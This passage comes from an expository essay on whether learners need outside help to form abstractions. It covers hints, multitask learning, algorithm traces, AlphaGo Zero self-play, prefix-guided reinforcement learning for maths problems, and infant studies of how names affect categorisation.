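where u(x) is the activity in the teacher's layer and v(x) the activity in the student's. They then trained the whole student by distillation. On a standard set of small photographs, a 19-layer student with about 2.5 million parameters got 91.6% right, while its teacher, with about 9 million, got 90.2%. The student trained on the same photographs as the teacher, so the hint brought in no outside facts about them. This is closer to Bengio's idea than the other methods here, because it starts the student's lower layers near a solution that another network has already found. But hints turned out not to be essential for this design either. Mishkin and Matas, in *All you need is a good init* (2015), trained the same kind of thin network with better starting parameters and no teacher, and it got about 94% right.

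### Extra facts and extra tasks

A helper may know something about the rule a network has to learn without knowing the rule itself. From 1990, Yaser Abu-Mostafa used the word "hint" for a general property of that rule. For instance, someone who doesn't know how to recognise a tree from pixels can still know that a picture of a tree shows a tree after it is shifted sideways. To teach the network this hint, a program can make pairs of pictures that differ only in position and add the squared difference between the network's two answers to the loss. The pictures don't need labels, so the program can make as many pairs as needed. Such a hint eliminates many wrong rules at once.

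Rich Caruana's *Multitask Learning* (1997) instead gives a network additional things to predict. In one study, the main task was to use what doctors know before admission to estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Laboratory results, in effect privileged information, would have been useful inputs, but they weren't available until later. Caruana made them extra outputs, so the network had to predict them from the same early information. Because the lower layers served all the tasks, they developed features they would have been less likely to learn from the main task alone. After training, the extra outputs were no longer needed.

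### Copying an algorithm step by step

Algorithm traces give much more detailed help. The CLRS benchmark tests whether networks can learn 30 classical algorithms for tasks such as sorting numbers and finding the shortest route. It supplies each problem, its answer and every intermediate state of the algorithm. Bubble sort, for example, repeatedly compares two items and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Its trace gives the current order and the two items under comparison at each step. The networks train on problems with up to 16 items and are then tested on problems with 64. The hope is that by learning the steps, a network will learn a procedure that works at any size.

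*Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2023) compared training with and without the traces on 18 algorithms. In the standard set-up, the networks trained without traces did better on 12 of them, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The table gives scores out of 100 for six of the algorithms. The last column shows scores with an added rule that applies only to some tasks.

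| Algorithm | No trace | Trace as targets | Trace with Hint-ReLIC | No trace, redesigned | Redesigned, with order rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 77.3 | 75.3 | 92.7 | 90.7 | 98.7 |
| Heapsort | 68.5 | 32.1 | 95.2 | 90.7 | 98.7 |
| Binary search | 93.2 | 74.6 | 89.7 | 85.3 | 87.1 |
| Strongly connected components | 57.6 | 38.5 | 76.8 | 66.4 | – |
| Articulation points | 82.0 | 88.9 | 98.5 | 94.6 | – |
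| Floyd–Warshall shortest paths | 40.8 | 46.5 | 72.2 | 42.2 | – |

In the sorting results, scores depended heavily on which steps the networks were trained to follow. All sorting algorithms turn the same input into the same output, but networks trained to follow bubble sort scored 79.9, while those trained to follow heapsort, which arranges the numbers in a tree, scored 32.1. The heapsort traces were just as correct, but this kind of network couldn't make good use of them.

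Rodionov and Prokhorenkova say one reason traces can hurt is that classical algorithms mostly do one thing at a time, but these networks update every item at once. When they looked inside networks trained to sort without traces, they found nearly all of the final answer in place after the first few steps. Networks trained on the trace of insertion sort settled their answers more gradually and in sequence, as the algorithm does.

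The other problem is that a network may learn the steps and the answer as two separate tasks, like a pupil who copies out the working of a sum and then guesses the result. The networks trained on insertion sort often gave final answers that did not match the intermediate ones meant to lead to them.

Some of the apparent benefit of traces also came from the design of the networks. A network trained on traces feeds its prediction for each step into the next, which gives it extra computation that the usual network without traces lacks. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova gave the network without traces the same loop but didn't specify what it should pass between steps. They also removed information about the items' positions where the answer didn't depend on it, and set the number of steps by the size of the problem. The redesigned networks beat those trained on ordinary traces on 14 of the 18 algorithms.

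The network got its best sorting score when the researchers added one more rule to its training. The correct order of a list depends only on which numbers are larger than which, so 2, 9, 5 and 10, 80, 31 should lead to the same steps. The researchers trained the network to treat such lists alike, without demonstrating which steps to use. This rule is a hint in Abu-Mostafa's sense, so the network still had help from people who understand sorting.

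For most of the graph problems, which involve points joined by links, traces still helped when the method used them better. Hint-ReLIC (Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to ignore whatever doesn't matter at the current step, such as the rest of the list when bubble sort compares two numbers. Its advantage was largest on Floyd–Warshall, which finds the shortest route between every pair of points. There it scored 72.2, against 42.2 for the redesigned network without traces.

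Later work suggests that part of the trouble was a mismatch between the trace and the network. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024), Rodionov and Prokhorenkova built networks that must move between a fixed set of distinct states, as a classical algorithm does. When trained on the algorithm's steps, these networks got perfect test scores on several problems, and the researchers could prove that the learned procedures were correct for any input. So detailed steps can greatly help a learner that can carry them out as intended.

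### Could the learner have got the help elsewhere?

Most of the evidence on privileged information has little bearing on Bengio's local minima. The loss of an SVM is bowl-shaped, and Lapin and colleagues proved that SVM+ also has essentially one solution. The simple learners in Lopez-Paz and colleagues' artificial experiments have bowl-shaped losses too. None of these learners can get stuck in a poor local minimum, so the comments must help by adding information. The unaided learner's steady improvement with more examples fits this explanation. Abu-Mostafa's hints and Caruana's extra tasks add information too, but in a deep network they may also make the search easier by changing the slope of the loss.

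*FitNets* is the clearest case of hints making the search easier, since student and teacher had the same photographs. The teacher's wider layers let it find a solution without hints, which it then passed on to a network that was harder to train. This resembles Bengio's account of how a concept spreads from a lucky discoverer to everyone else. The later success with better starting parameters suggests, as the shape-matching task did, that the thin networks needed hints only because of how people trained them. Algorithm traces were also meant to guide the search, but the sorting results show that they can lead to a procedure that doesn't suit the learner.

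The methods also differ in how much the helper has to know. Someone has to understand heapsort to write out its steps, and the ideal teacher in Vapnik and Izmailov's proof has to know the best boundary. Whoever supplies one of Abu-Mostafa's hints needs to know only a property of the concept. Laboratory results, protein structures and a patient's later tests come from measurement, and people can record them without knowing the abstraction. A doctor working alone could remember how earlier patients' tests turned out and use those memories in the same way, so an unaided learner with a good memory can get some of what these methods supply.

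## Go and hard mathematics: reward alone against human solutions

In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a reward that depends on the result, and changes its parameters to make whatever led to high rewards more likely. A program that learns only from reward is an unaided learner, so comparing it with one that also gets human examples directly tests Bengio's claim. In the board game Go, a program trained on reward alone surpassed the best human players. On hard mathematics problems, small language models that get only rewards can learn very slowly or not at all.

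### Learning Go with and without human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. Over thousands of years, players have developed many tactics and standard openings. The first versions of AlphaGo, a program by DeepMind, drew on this experience. According to Quanta Magazine (2017), they first learned to imitate 100,000 games by top amateurs, then improved by playing against themselves. One version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

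Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues then built AlphaGo Zero, which trained without any human games (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017). They gave it the rules but started it from random parameters, so its first moves were random. In three days it played 4.9 million games against itself.

To test how much human games helped, the researchers trained a second network of the same design to predict expert players' moves. This network played better at first, but the self-taught one was beating it within 24 hours. The human-trained network still predicted professionals' moves better, so imitating experts more accurately did not make it better at winning. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol.

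A network can make better use of human games by imitating them and then improving by self-play than by imitation alone. AlphaGo Master was trained this way. It had almost the same design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but used human games and some hand-designed inputs. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11. Human games were therefore unnecessary even as a starting point. The match doesn't show that human games held Master back, because the two programs differed in other ways.

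AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go. After three hours it captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. After 19 hours its games showed a grasp of influence, territory and which groups of stones can survive. It found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variants that were previously unknown. But it learned ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although they are among the first things people learn.

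Something similar happened in chess. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the internal representations of AlphaZero, a related program that had also taught itself.

Influence in Go is an abstraction, because positions that share it can look completely different. AlphaGo Zero learned it unaided, so a learner can reach abstractions without help, at least in games. This doesn't show that a person could do the same alone. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000 games, and AlphaGo Zero played about 27 times that many in three days. Silver and colleagues note that human knowledge of Go also comes from millions of games, so AlphaGo Zero's amount of experience is closer to that of a whole tradition of players than to that of a single player.

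### Why self-play kept improving

A beginner who only played against a champion would lose every game and couldn't tell good moves from bad ones by the results. In self-play, the opponent is exactly as strong as the learner and improves along with it. Every game has a winner and a loser, however badly both sides play, so there is always a difference between winning and losing play to learn from.

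The result of a game is still a crude signal, since it doesn't show which moves were good. AlphaGo Zero got a more detailed signal from tree search, which explores possible continuations before each move. The network first gives every move a probability and estimates who will win. The search then runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. It favours moves that have led to good positions, and moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. The search's probability for each move is the share of simulations that move received.

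Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search discovers that A runs into trouble a few moves later, so it spends 320 simulations on A, 1,200 on B and 80 on C. Its probabilities are then 20%, 75% and 5%. Training moves the network towards these numbers, so the next search starts from better suggestions and can find still better moves. Leaving out a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large, the loss for each position is

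L = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ ln pₐ

where z is the result of the game (+1 or −1), v is the network's prediction of it, πₐ is the search's probability for move a, and pₐ is the network's. The second part is lowest when the network's probabilities match those of the search.

The search's probabilities work like intermediate targets, because they correct the network on every move. But the learner produces them itself, using only the rules and what it has learned so far. The search also helps the learner avoid getting stuck, since looking ahead can reveal a good move that the network rates poorly. Even at the end of training, the program was much stronger with search. Silver and colleagues rated the full program at 5,185 Elo and the network without search at 3,055, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

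Better network design also helped. When Silver and colleagues trained different networks on the same set of games, adding skip connections raised the program's rating by more than 600 points.

Few tasks outside games offer these advantages. The rules of Go determine exactly what position follows each move, so a program can look ahead without error, and it can play as many games as its computers allow. A child learning the concept "mammal" has no exact simulator and no opponent to improve against.

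### From AlphaZero back to grandmasters

A program that has found a concept alone can then help people learn it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero's internal representations and taught them to four top grandmasters through positions that illustrated each concept. All four became better at solving such positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge that people lack but can grasp.

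This fits Bengio's account of how a concept spreads from a rare discoverer to others. But four players are too few to show how well the method would work for others, and solving illustrative positions is easier than recognising when a concept applies in a real game. Schut and colleagues explain in the 2025 journal version that their method looks specifically for concepts that are both new and teachable. Its success therefore does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. It also does not show that the grandmasters would never have found these concepts alone.

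### Eight attempts and nothing to learn from

A mathematics problem doesn't become easier when the learner is weak, as an opponent in self-play does. Language models can still learn mathematics from reward if a program can check their final answers. In a widely used method called GRPO, the model writes several solutions to the same problem. Each gets a reward r of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With eight attempts, the score of attempt i is its reward minus the group's average:

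Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₈) / 8

Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, in proportion to the score.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Average reward | Score of each correct attempt | Score of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and so is the update. The model has used a lot of computing time without learning anything from the problem. The update is also zero if all eight succeed, but then the model has little left to learn.

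Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how often this happens. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures is

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

With eight attempts, this chance is 99% if the model succeeds half the time, 8% if it succeeds once in 100 attempts, and 0.08% if it succeeds once in 10,000. Liao and colleagues point out that the true slope may not be flat. There are too few successes to estimate it. This stall differs from the one in hidden parities, where even the exact slope is almost useless. More attempts would help here, but the model may need an enormous number of them.

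Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, explain why the number grows so quickly. If a solution takes n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, it gets them all right with probability pⁿ. With 20 steps and a 50% chance at each, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. This is an extreme case of sparse reward, where success is so rare that the learner has almost nothing to learn from. But if someone reveals the first 19 steps, the model succeeds about half the time. It can learn the last step, then the last two, and so on back to the beginning. The model then needs n short searches instead of one whose length grows exponentially with n.

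### Starting from part of a human solution

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to real mathematics problems. They collected 256 problems that a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had failed to solve in 128 attempts at each. For each problem, they looked for the shortest prefix (opening section) of a human-written solution from which the model could reach the right answer at least once. If no prefix they tried worked, they used a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution.

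The researchers trained the model on each problem both with and without its prefix. When they included the prefix, they also instructed the model to study the partial solution and continue from where it ended. The reward depended only on the final answer, and they never trained the model to reproduce the prefix. The human solution was therefore a form of privileged information.

Suppose a problem requires four ideas in a row, and the model has a one-in-ten chance of finding each. It succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts, so a group of eight attempts almost never contains a success. If the prefix supplies the first two ideas, the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, and about one group in 13 contains a success it can learn from. Practice might then raise its chance of finding the last two ideas to 90% each. Without the prefix, it still has to find the first two ideas, but it now usually finishes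 once it has them. It succeeds about once in 123 attempts, often enough to learn from reward alone.

Qu and colleagues think that this transfer also depends on the model's tendency to revisit earlier steps. When it rechecks or restates part of the prefix, it practises continuing from places it might reach by itself. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to anything in the prefix. With this instruction, it solved more problems when given the prefix but did worse without it. Under the normal instruction, its unaided solutions often contained ideas from the solutions it had written with help. So besides making the search easier, the prefixes apparently gave the model some information about how to solve these problems.

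The first two columns of the table give the percentage of the hard problems that the model solved without a prefix. The last two give the percentage of first attempts that were right on problems from two 2025 mathematics contests, AIME and HMMT.

| Training | Hard problems, first attempt | Hard problems, at least once in 16 | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
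| Reward alone | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| Reward with prefixes | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Imitating full solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 24.5 |
| Reward alone, plus 1,000 easy problems | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| Reward with prefixes, plus 1,000 easy problems | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

Prefixes helped, but reward alone also raised the model's score on the hard problems from 0.6% to 13.6%. Qu and colleagues overstate the difficulty of many of these problems when they call them unsolvable with standard reinforcement learning. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has about a 77% chance of failing 128 times in a row. In a smaller experiment on one hard problem, the model often earned no reward until it succeeded once by luck, then learned the solution quickly. Prefixes shorten the wait for this first success. Their largest effect was on the number of problems the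 model could solve at least once in 16 attempts.

Other ways of getting the first success worked less well. Rewarding the model for more varied output made its writing increasingly random, and it solved few additional problems. Adding easy problems was meant to teach skills that carry over to hard ones, but training concentrated on the problems the model could already solve, an effect known as ray interference. With 1,000 easy problems included, the model's first-attempt score on the hard ones was 2.2% without prefixes and 14.0% with them. The easy problems were still good practice for the contests. With them included, prefixes made almost no difference on AIME but still helped on HMMT.

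Training the model to copy full human solutions gave the worst results. Qu and colleagues explain that these solutions are written in a very different style from the model's own reasoning, so copying them disrupts what it can already do. As in Go, imitating people had limits that training with reward could overcome. Qu and colleagues also warn that prefixes may not be enough when the model lacks the knowledge a problem requires.

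### Adjusting the help to the learner

The right amount of help changes as the learner improves. Amani and colleagues' method reveals more of a problem's solution if the model's average reward on that problem is too low, and less if it is high enough. They tested this on an artificial task with 16 input bits. After each input bit, the model writes a bit of its own choice, then states whether the number of 1s so far, among the input bits and its own, is odd or even. Random guessing gets the whole sequence right once in 65,536 attempts.

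The model first trained on 1,024 worked examples, which taught it the format but not the rule. With reward alone, it made no further progress. With adaptively revealed solutions, it learned the whole task in under 700 training steps. With an older method that revealed parts of solutions without adjusting to the learner, it still made mistakes after more than 16,000 steps.

Amani and colleagues also report gains over reward alone on three sets of ordinary mathematics problems. But they found no benefit for models that had already learned to follow instructions or had seen most types of problem in earlier training. Qu's model had been trained to follow instructions and still benefited, perhaps because Qu and colleagues selected only problems it kept failing.

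In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, Beliaev (2026) adjusts the length of the prefixes to keep the model's success rate near 50%, then removes them. An even split between successes and failures gives the most pairs of a right and a wrong attempt to compare. Four successes and four failures give 16 pairs, whereas one success and seven failures give seven. After this training, a model with 1.7 billion parameters solved 48.2% of new problems without any prefix, compared with 36.2% after training with fixed-length prefixes and 30.1% after training on reward alone.

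Each kind of training used the same amount of computing, apart from an initial measurement of how hard the problems were. Doubling the number of attempts per problem within the same budget raised the score for reward alone only to 31.7%. After training with adjusted prefixes, the model solved on its first attempt about 17% of the problems it had originally failed in all 16 attempts. The advantage over reward alone was 22 percentage points for a model with 0.6 billion parameters but only 9 for one with 4 billion, so the stronger learner needed less help.

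Liao and colleagues let the model write its own hints. When all its attempts at a problem fail, it condenses a reference solution into a short plan, then tries again with the plan in view. If it still fails, it gets a more informative plan. The model still depends on outside help, because a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the reference solutions. Average scores on six mathematics tests were 2.0, 1.2 and 1.3 percentage points higher than with reward alone for three models. For the weakest of them, the share of training problems it never solved fell from 40% to 30%.

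These gains are modest, and extra computing may explain part of them, since Liao and colleagues measured 2.3 times the usual training time for one model. A faster version took 1.2 times the usual time, but its gains were 1.1, 0.8 and 0.2 points. A rival method that used hints from the much stronger GPT-5.2 did slightly worse than reward alone, perhaps because those hints revealed too much. A helper who knows more is therefore not necessarily better at judging what the learner needs next. Plans also worked better when the model kept rewriting them during training than when it wrote them only at the start.

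### Practising with help and working without it

A model that trains with prefixes might simply become good at finishing other people's solutions. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, correct for this by changing how much each attempt counts. Its weight is

w = P(attempt | problem) / P(attempt | problem and hint)

The weight is small if the model would almost never have written the solution without the hint. If it solves a problem 1% of the time alone and 50% with a hint, the average weight is 0.01/0.50 = 0.02 for a correct attempt and 0.99/0.50 = 1.98 for a wrong one. A correct attempt that merely copies the hint gets almost no credit, but one that the model might have reached alone gets much more.

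The researchers trained models of three sizes on 595 problems that the original model had failed 64 times in a row. They also tried their own versions of POPE and two other prefix methods, PrefixRL and BREAD. The table gives the average percentage of first attempts without hints that were correct on three other problem sets.

| Model size | Reward alone | PrefixRL | BREAD | POPE | Off-context correction |
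|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 27.8 | 28.4 | 29.5 | 30.3 | 31.7 |
| 3 billion | 23.5 | 23.4 | 22.7 | 24.0 | 25.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 17.6 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 17.9 | 19.4 |

With smaller models, PrefixRL and BREAD did worse than reward alone. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that only large models can reliably apply what they learn with hints to problems without hints. The results for the two smaller sizes come from a single training run each, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance. The corrected method did not make the smaller models more likely to solve a problem at least once in 16 attempts. It seems to have made them more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve, without helping them solve new ones.

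On the 595 training problems themselves, reward alone raised the largest model's first-attempt accuracy only from 0.7% to 1.0%. POPE's version reached 6.8%, and the corrected method 6.2%. Reward alone had done much better in the experiments of Qu and colleagues, and the length of training may partly explain the difference. Agrawal and colleagues went through their problems four times, with 16 attempts per problem each time, so the unaided model got only 64 more attempts at each problem after already failing it 64 times.

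A reference solution can also help without the solver seeing it. In *LE CRITIQUE*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) show it only to a second network, which predicts how likely an unfinished attempt is to succeed. These predictions help identify which steps deserve credit. The benefit was largest for Sudoku puzzles, where the second network saw the completed grid. The solver can't come to rely on the solution, because it always works without it. But this method only makes the signal from rewards more precise, so the solver still needs a first success.

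### When reward alone is enough

DeepSeek-R1-Zero looks like a mathematical counterpart to AlphaGo Zero. DeepSeek introduced it in January 2025 and trained it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This training gave the model no worked solutions to imitate, yet it learned to write long chains of thought in which it checked and corrected itself. DeepSeek reported that the model's first-attempt score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

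Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from random parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a language model already trained on a vast amount of human text, including explanations, proofs and worked solutions. With its starting success rate of 15.6%, about three quarters of groups of eight attempts would contain a success if all the problems were equally hard. A network with random parameters would write gibberish and almost never earn a reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero therefore shows that reward can turn an occasional success into a dependable skill, but it provides little evidence about whether a learner could reach the same mathematics without other people's solutions, since it had trained on so many of them.

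Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds to such a model. Amani and colleagues cite studies in which it mainly made the model more likely to produce solutions that it already had a fair chance of finding. Qu and colleagues cite other work in which careful training did more than this.

Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) found in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* that the length of a problem also matters. They used artificial word problems and set the number of links between the given facts and the answer. They compared rewarding only the final answer with rewarding each step of a reference solution that the model reached. A model that found the answer by another route still got full credit, so it did not need to copy the reference.

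| Links in the problem | Original model | Reward for the answer | Reward for each step reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13% | 68% | 65% |
| 16 | 6% | 8% | 42% |
| 24 | 6% | 9% | 19% |

With eight links, rewarding only the answer worked slightly better than rewarding steps. With 16 links, rewarding only the answer barely improved the original model, while rewarding steps raised its score to 42%. Fu and colleagues also trained a model on some of POPE's hardest problems, which it had failed in all 16 shorter attempts. Prefixes worked better on these problems than rewarding only the answer, and rewarding steps worked best.

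Reward alone is therefore enough when the learner already succeeds sometimes, or when the task adjusts to its level, as in self-play. It becomes impractical when success takes many correct steps in a row and partial progress earns nothing. Showing the learner part of a human solution can then help it get its first successes, and it can often keep the skill after the help ends. But a problem too hard for one of these small models may be easy for a larger one, so none of these experiments identifies mathematics that every learner would need help to reach.

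## Names and visual categories in infants and in image models

A name is a much simpler kind of help than part of a human solution to a mathematics problem. Bengio's example of how people pass on concepts is an adult who says "mammal" while a child looks at a bat. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested whether names help babies form categories, mostly with babies too young to say the names themselves. Computer scientists have made a similar comparison by training image models on pictures with and without captions.

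### What babies look at after a series of examples

Babies lose interest in things they have seen before, and psychologists use this to find out what a baby has noticed. In the familiarisation method, a baby sees several members of one category, one at a time. Then two new objects appear together. One belongs to the same category and the other doesn't. A baby who has noticed what the first objects share should spend longer on the outsider:

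novelty preference = time on the outsider / time on both objects

A score of 50% means no preference, but it doesn't always mean that the baby has formed no category. Babies who are still taking in the examples sometimes prefer the familiar kind of object, so a group can average near 50% even if some of the babies have learned the category.

*Consistent (but not variable) names as invitations to form object categories* (Waxman and Braun, 2005) describes the experiment that started this line of work. In 1995, Waxman and Markow gave babies of 12 to 13 months four toys from one category, such as four animals. The experimenter used an invented name with some babies ("See the blicket?") and said only "See here?" to the others. Every baby then got two new toys, such as another animal and a fruit, and heard the same words as before. Babies who had heard the name preferred the fruit, while the others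 showed no reliable preference. The name made a difference only for broad categories. When the category was narrow, such as horses, babies who had heard no name already did as well as the test could measure.

Balaban and Waxman (1997) tested whether tones help infants form categories as well as words do. They showed nine-month-olds a series of pig drawings, accompanied either by a phrase such as "A pig!" or by tones with the same loudness, length and pauses. The babies then saw a rabbit beside a new pig, and only those who had heard the phrase looked longer at the rabbit.

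Waxman and Braun tested 54 babies aged about 12 and a half months, in three groups of 18. When all four toys had the same name, the babies' average score was 64%. The averages were 56% when each toy had a different name and 57% when the toys had no names, neither reliably different from chance. Waxman and Braun conclude that a shared name prompts babies to look for what the objects have in common. However, the gap between the first group and the other two was significant only on a one-sided test, so the evidence that the shared name made the difference is weaker than it appears from the scores.

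Different names seem to help infants tell objects apart. In Xu (1999), ten-month-olds watched a ball and a duck come out from behind a screen in turn. They had trouble keeping track of two separate objects if both were called "a toy", but managed it if one was called "a ball" and the other "a duck". LaTourrette and Waxman later found a similar effect on 12-month-olds' memory, reported in Northwestern University's *naming guides how 12 month old infants encode and remember objects* (2020). Babies who heard one name for a set of objects mainly remembered what the objects shared, while those who heard a separate name for each remembered what was special about it.

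### Names that merge and split categories

In these experiments, babies saw examples of only one category, so a name might just have kept them looking longer. In *Labels can override perceptual categories in early infancy*, Plunkett, Hu and Cohen (2008) tested whether names could change which categories babies formed. They showed ten-month-olds eight cartoon animals that differed in their necks, legs, ears and tails. In one set, these features varied freely. In the other, they went together (long necks always came with thick tails, for example), so the animals fell into two clusters.

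The test was silent and paired the average of all eight animals with an animal typical of one cluster. A baby who has put all the animals in one category should find the average one boring and look at it less than half the time. A baby who has formed two categories should find it odd, because it falls between them. The table shows the results for 24 babies in each experiment, as reported in *The Impact of Labels on Visual Categorisation* (Gliozzi, Mayor and colleagues, 2008).

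| Animals | Names | Time on the average animal | Categories formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features vary freely | None | 44.2% | One |
| Two clusters | None | 56.1% | Two |
| Two clusters | Two, matching the clusters | 55.1% | Two |
| Two clusters | Two, assigned at random | 50.3% | None |
| Two clusters | One for all the animals | 45.8% | One |

The babies found the two clusters without names, and names that matched the clusters didn't help them do better. When the names were random, the babies didn't form the categories, and when they heard a single name for everything, they formed one category instead of two. So even misleading names influenced the babies.

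Althaus and Westermann (2015), in *Labels constructively shape object categories in 10-month-old infants*, offer another explanation for the merging. Ten-month-olds, unlike four-month-olds, notice which features go together, but a name that conflicts with what they see may overload them, so that they go back to processing objects more simply, as younger babies do, and see only one category. A better test would be whether two names can make babies split a category, because splitting requires more attention to detail.

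Althaus and Westermann turned a drawing of one invented animal into another in 18 small steps and showed eight of the resulting pictures to 63 ten-month-olds. Babies who saw the pictures in silence, or heard one name for all of them, formed a single category. Babies who heard "geepee" for one end of the range and "boota" for the other formed two. Another 17 babies heard a bell and a xylophone instead of the two names and did not divide the animals into two categories.

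The researchers call this evidence "unequivocal", which is too strong. Their most direct test paired the overall average with the average of one half, and no group preferred either picture. They inferred the categories from other trials that paired one of these averages with a completely new animal. The result for the bell and xylophone was also marginal, and it depends on treating a preference for the familiar picture as a sign of learning.

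If the result holds, the names added information. There are 35 ways to divide eight pictures into two equal groups, so the names carried up to log₂ 35 ≈ 5 bits about which division the speaker had in mind. The babies who heard nothing had grouped the pictures in a different and equally reasonable way, unlike a stalled network, which has failed to find a better solution.

A baby might not need to understand what a name is for this to happen. Gliozzi and colleagues built a small network that treats the name as one more feature of the animal. Each input I is a list of eight numbers, four for the drawing and four for the name. The unit whose own numbers W are closest to the input moves a little towards it:

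W ← W + a(I − W)

Here *a* sets the size of the move. Training does not specify which category is correct. If two drawings are 0.3 apart and their names are 0.4 apart, the combined distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so different names increase the distance between the animals. A shared name adds no distance, and the visual difference becomes a smaller part of the whole. Networks of this kind reproduced all five of Plunkett's results after one exposure to each animal. However, Gliozzi and colleagues expect such learning to be short-lived, and the babies were tested immediately after the examples.

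Some evidence suggests that names have a longer effect for single objects. Twomey and Westermann (2018) asked parents of ten-month-olds to play with two new toys at home for a week and to name only one of them. When the babies later saw pictures of the toys in silence, they looked longer at the named one. This shows that a name can change how babies respond to an object after the naming has stopped, but the experiment didn't test whether a category lasts.

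### Do sounds simply compete with sight?

The psychologists Vladimir Sloutsky and Christopher Robinson doubt that names help at all. They argue that sounds distract babies from what they see, and that unfamiliar sounds distract them most. Babies hear speech all day, so a spoken name would distract them less than a series of tones. This would explain why the babies in Balaban and Waxman's study did better with names.

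The account predicts that babies will do best in silence, a condition that Balaban and Waxman had left out. Robinson and Sloutsky tested this in 2007 with 162 babies of 8 and 12 months, a large sample for this field. According to *Effects of Linguistic Labels on Visual Attention in Children and Young Adults*, babies were more likely to form a category when they heard names than when they heard other sounds, but they did best in silence. Other experiments had already shown that babies as young as three months can form categories, including some broad ones, from pictures alone.

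Competition between sound and sight can't easily explain all of these results, though. In Waxman and Braun's experiment, babies who heard different names, or only "Look here!", were also listening to ordinary speech, but only those who heard a shared name showed a reliable preference. If sound simply weakened vision, two unfamiliar names should have made Althaus and Westermann's babies see less detail, but they seem to have seen more.

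Timing may explain part of the conflict. In *Timing matters*, Althaus and Plunkett (2015) found that 12-month-olds showed less preference for a new object if they had heard the name at the same time as they saw the picture. Their eye movements suggested that they had still taken in the pictures, but the extra work had apparently shifted their preference towards familiar objects. A baby's preference for new objects, the usual measure of learning, can therefore fall even when the baby has learned something.

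Eye movements also show more directly what names do. Althaus and Mareschal (2014), in *Labels Direct Infants' Attention to Commonalities during Novel Category Learning*, found that 12-month-olds formed a new category when they heard speech but not when they heard other sounds. Only babies who heard a name were quick to look at the part that all the objects shared. In *Categorization in infancy*, babies formed the category both with names and in silence, but those who heard names kept their attention on the shared parts. In these experiments, a name works much like pointing, directing attention to something the baby could have found alone, as most babies did in one of them.

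Some of the benefit may have little to do with names as such. In *Categorization in 3- and 4-month-old infants*, Ferry, Hespos and Waxman (2010) found that 46 babies categorized better with words than with tones. Ferry and colleagues later found that lemur calls, which aren't names, also helped babies of that age. In *Speech Facilitates the Categorization of Motions in 9-Month-Old Infants*, English and Hebrew speech had the same effect on babies sorting movements, so the words did not have to sound familiar.

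A recent test with more safeguards found only a weak effect. In *Words and arbitrary actions in early object categorization*, Bothe, Trouillet and colleagues (2024) registered their method in advance and showed soft toys to 90 babies aged 10 to 14 months. Some babies heard an invented word with each toy, others saw a hand turn it over or rotate it, and others got both. After 30 babies had heard the word, the results were only 1.09 times as likely if babies had a preference at test as if they had none, which is almost no evidence either way. A different analysis did find a preference in this group. Babies who got both the word and the action showed no sign of having formed the category, so the extra cue did not help. This study also had no silent group for comparison.

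The best evidence that names help infants form categories concerns broad categories. Bothe and colleagues describe an experiment by Fulkerson and Haaf in which nine-month-olds formed narrow categories, such as horses or aeroplanes, whether they heard names, other sounds or nothing. Only babies who heard names formed broad categories, such as animals or vehicles. Waxman and Markow had earlier found the same pattern. Names therefore seem to matter more when the members of a category look less alike, as Bengio's argument predicts. Still, a baby who doesn't form a category in a few minutes may form it within a month of ordinary looking.

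### A few names at the beginning

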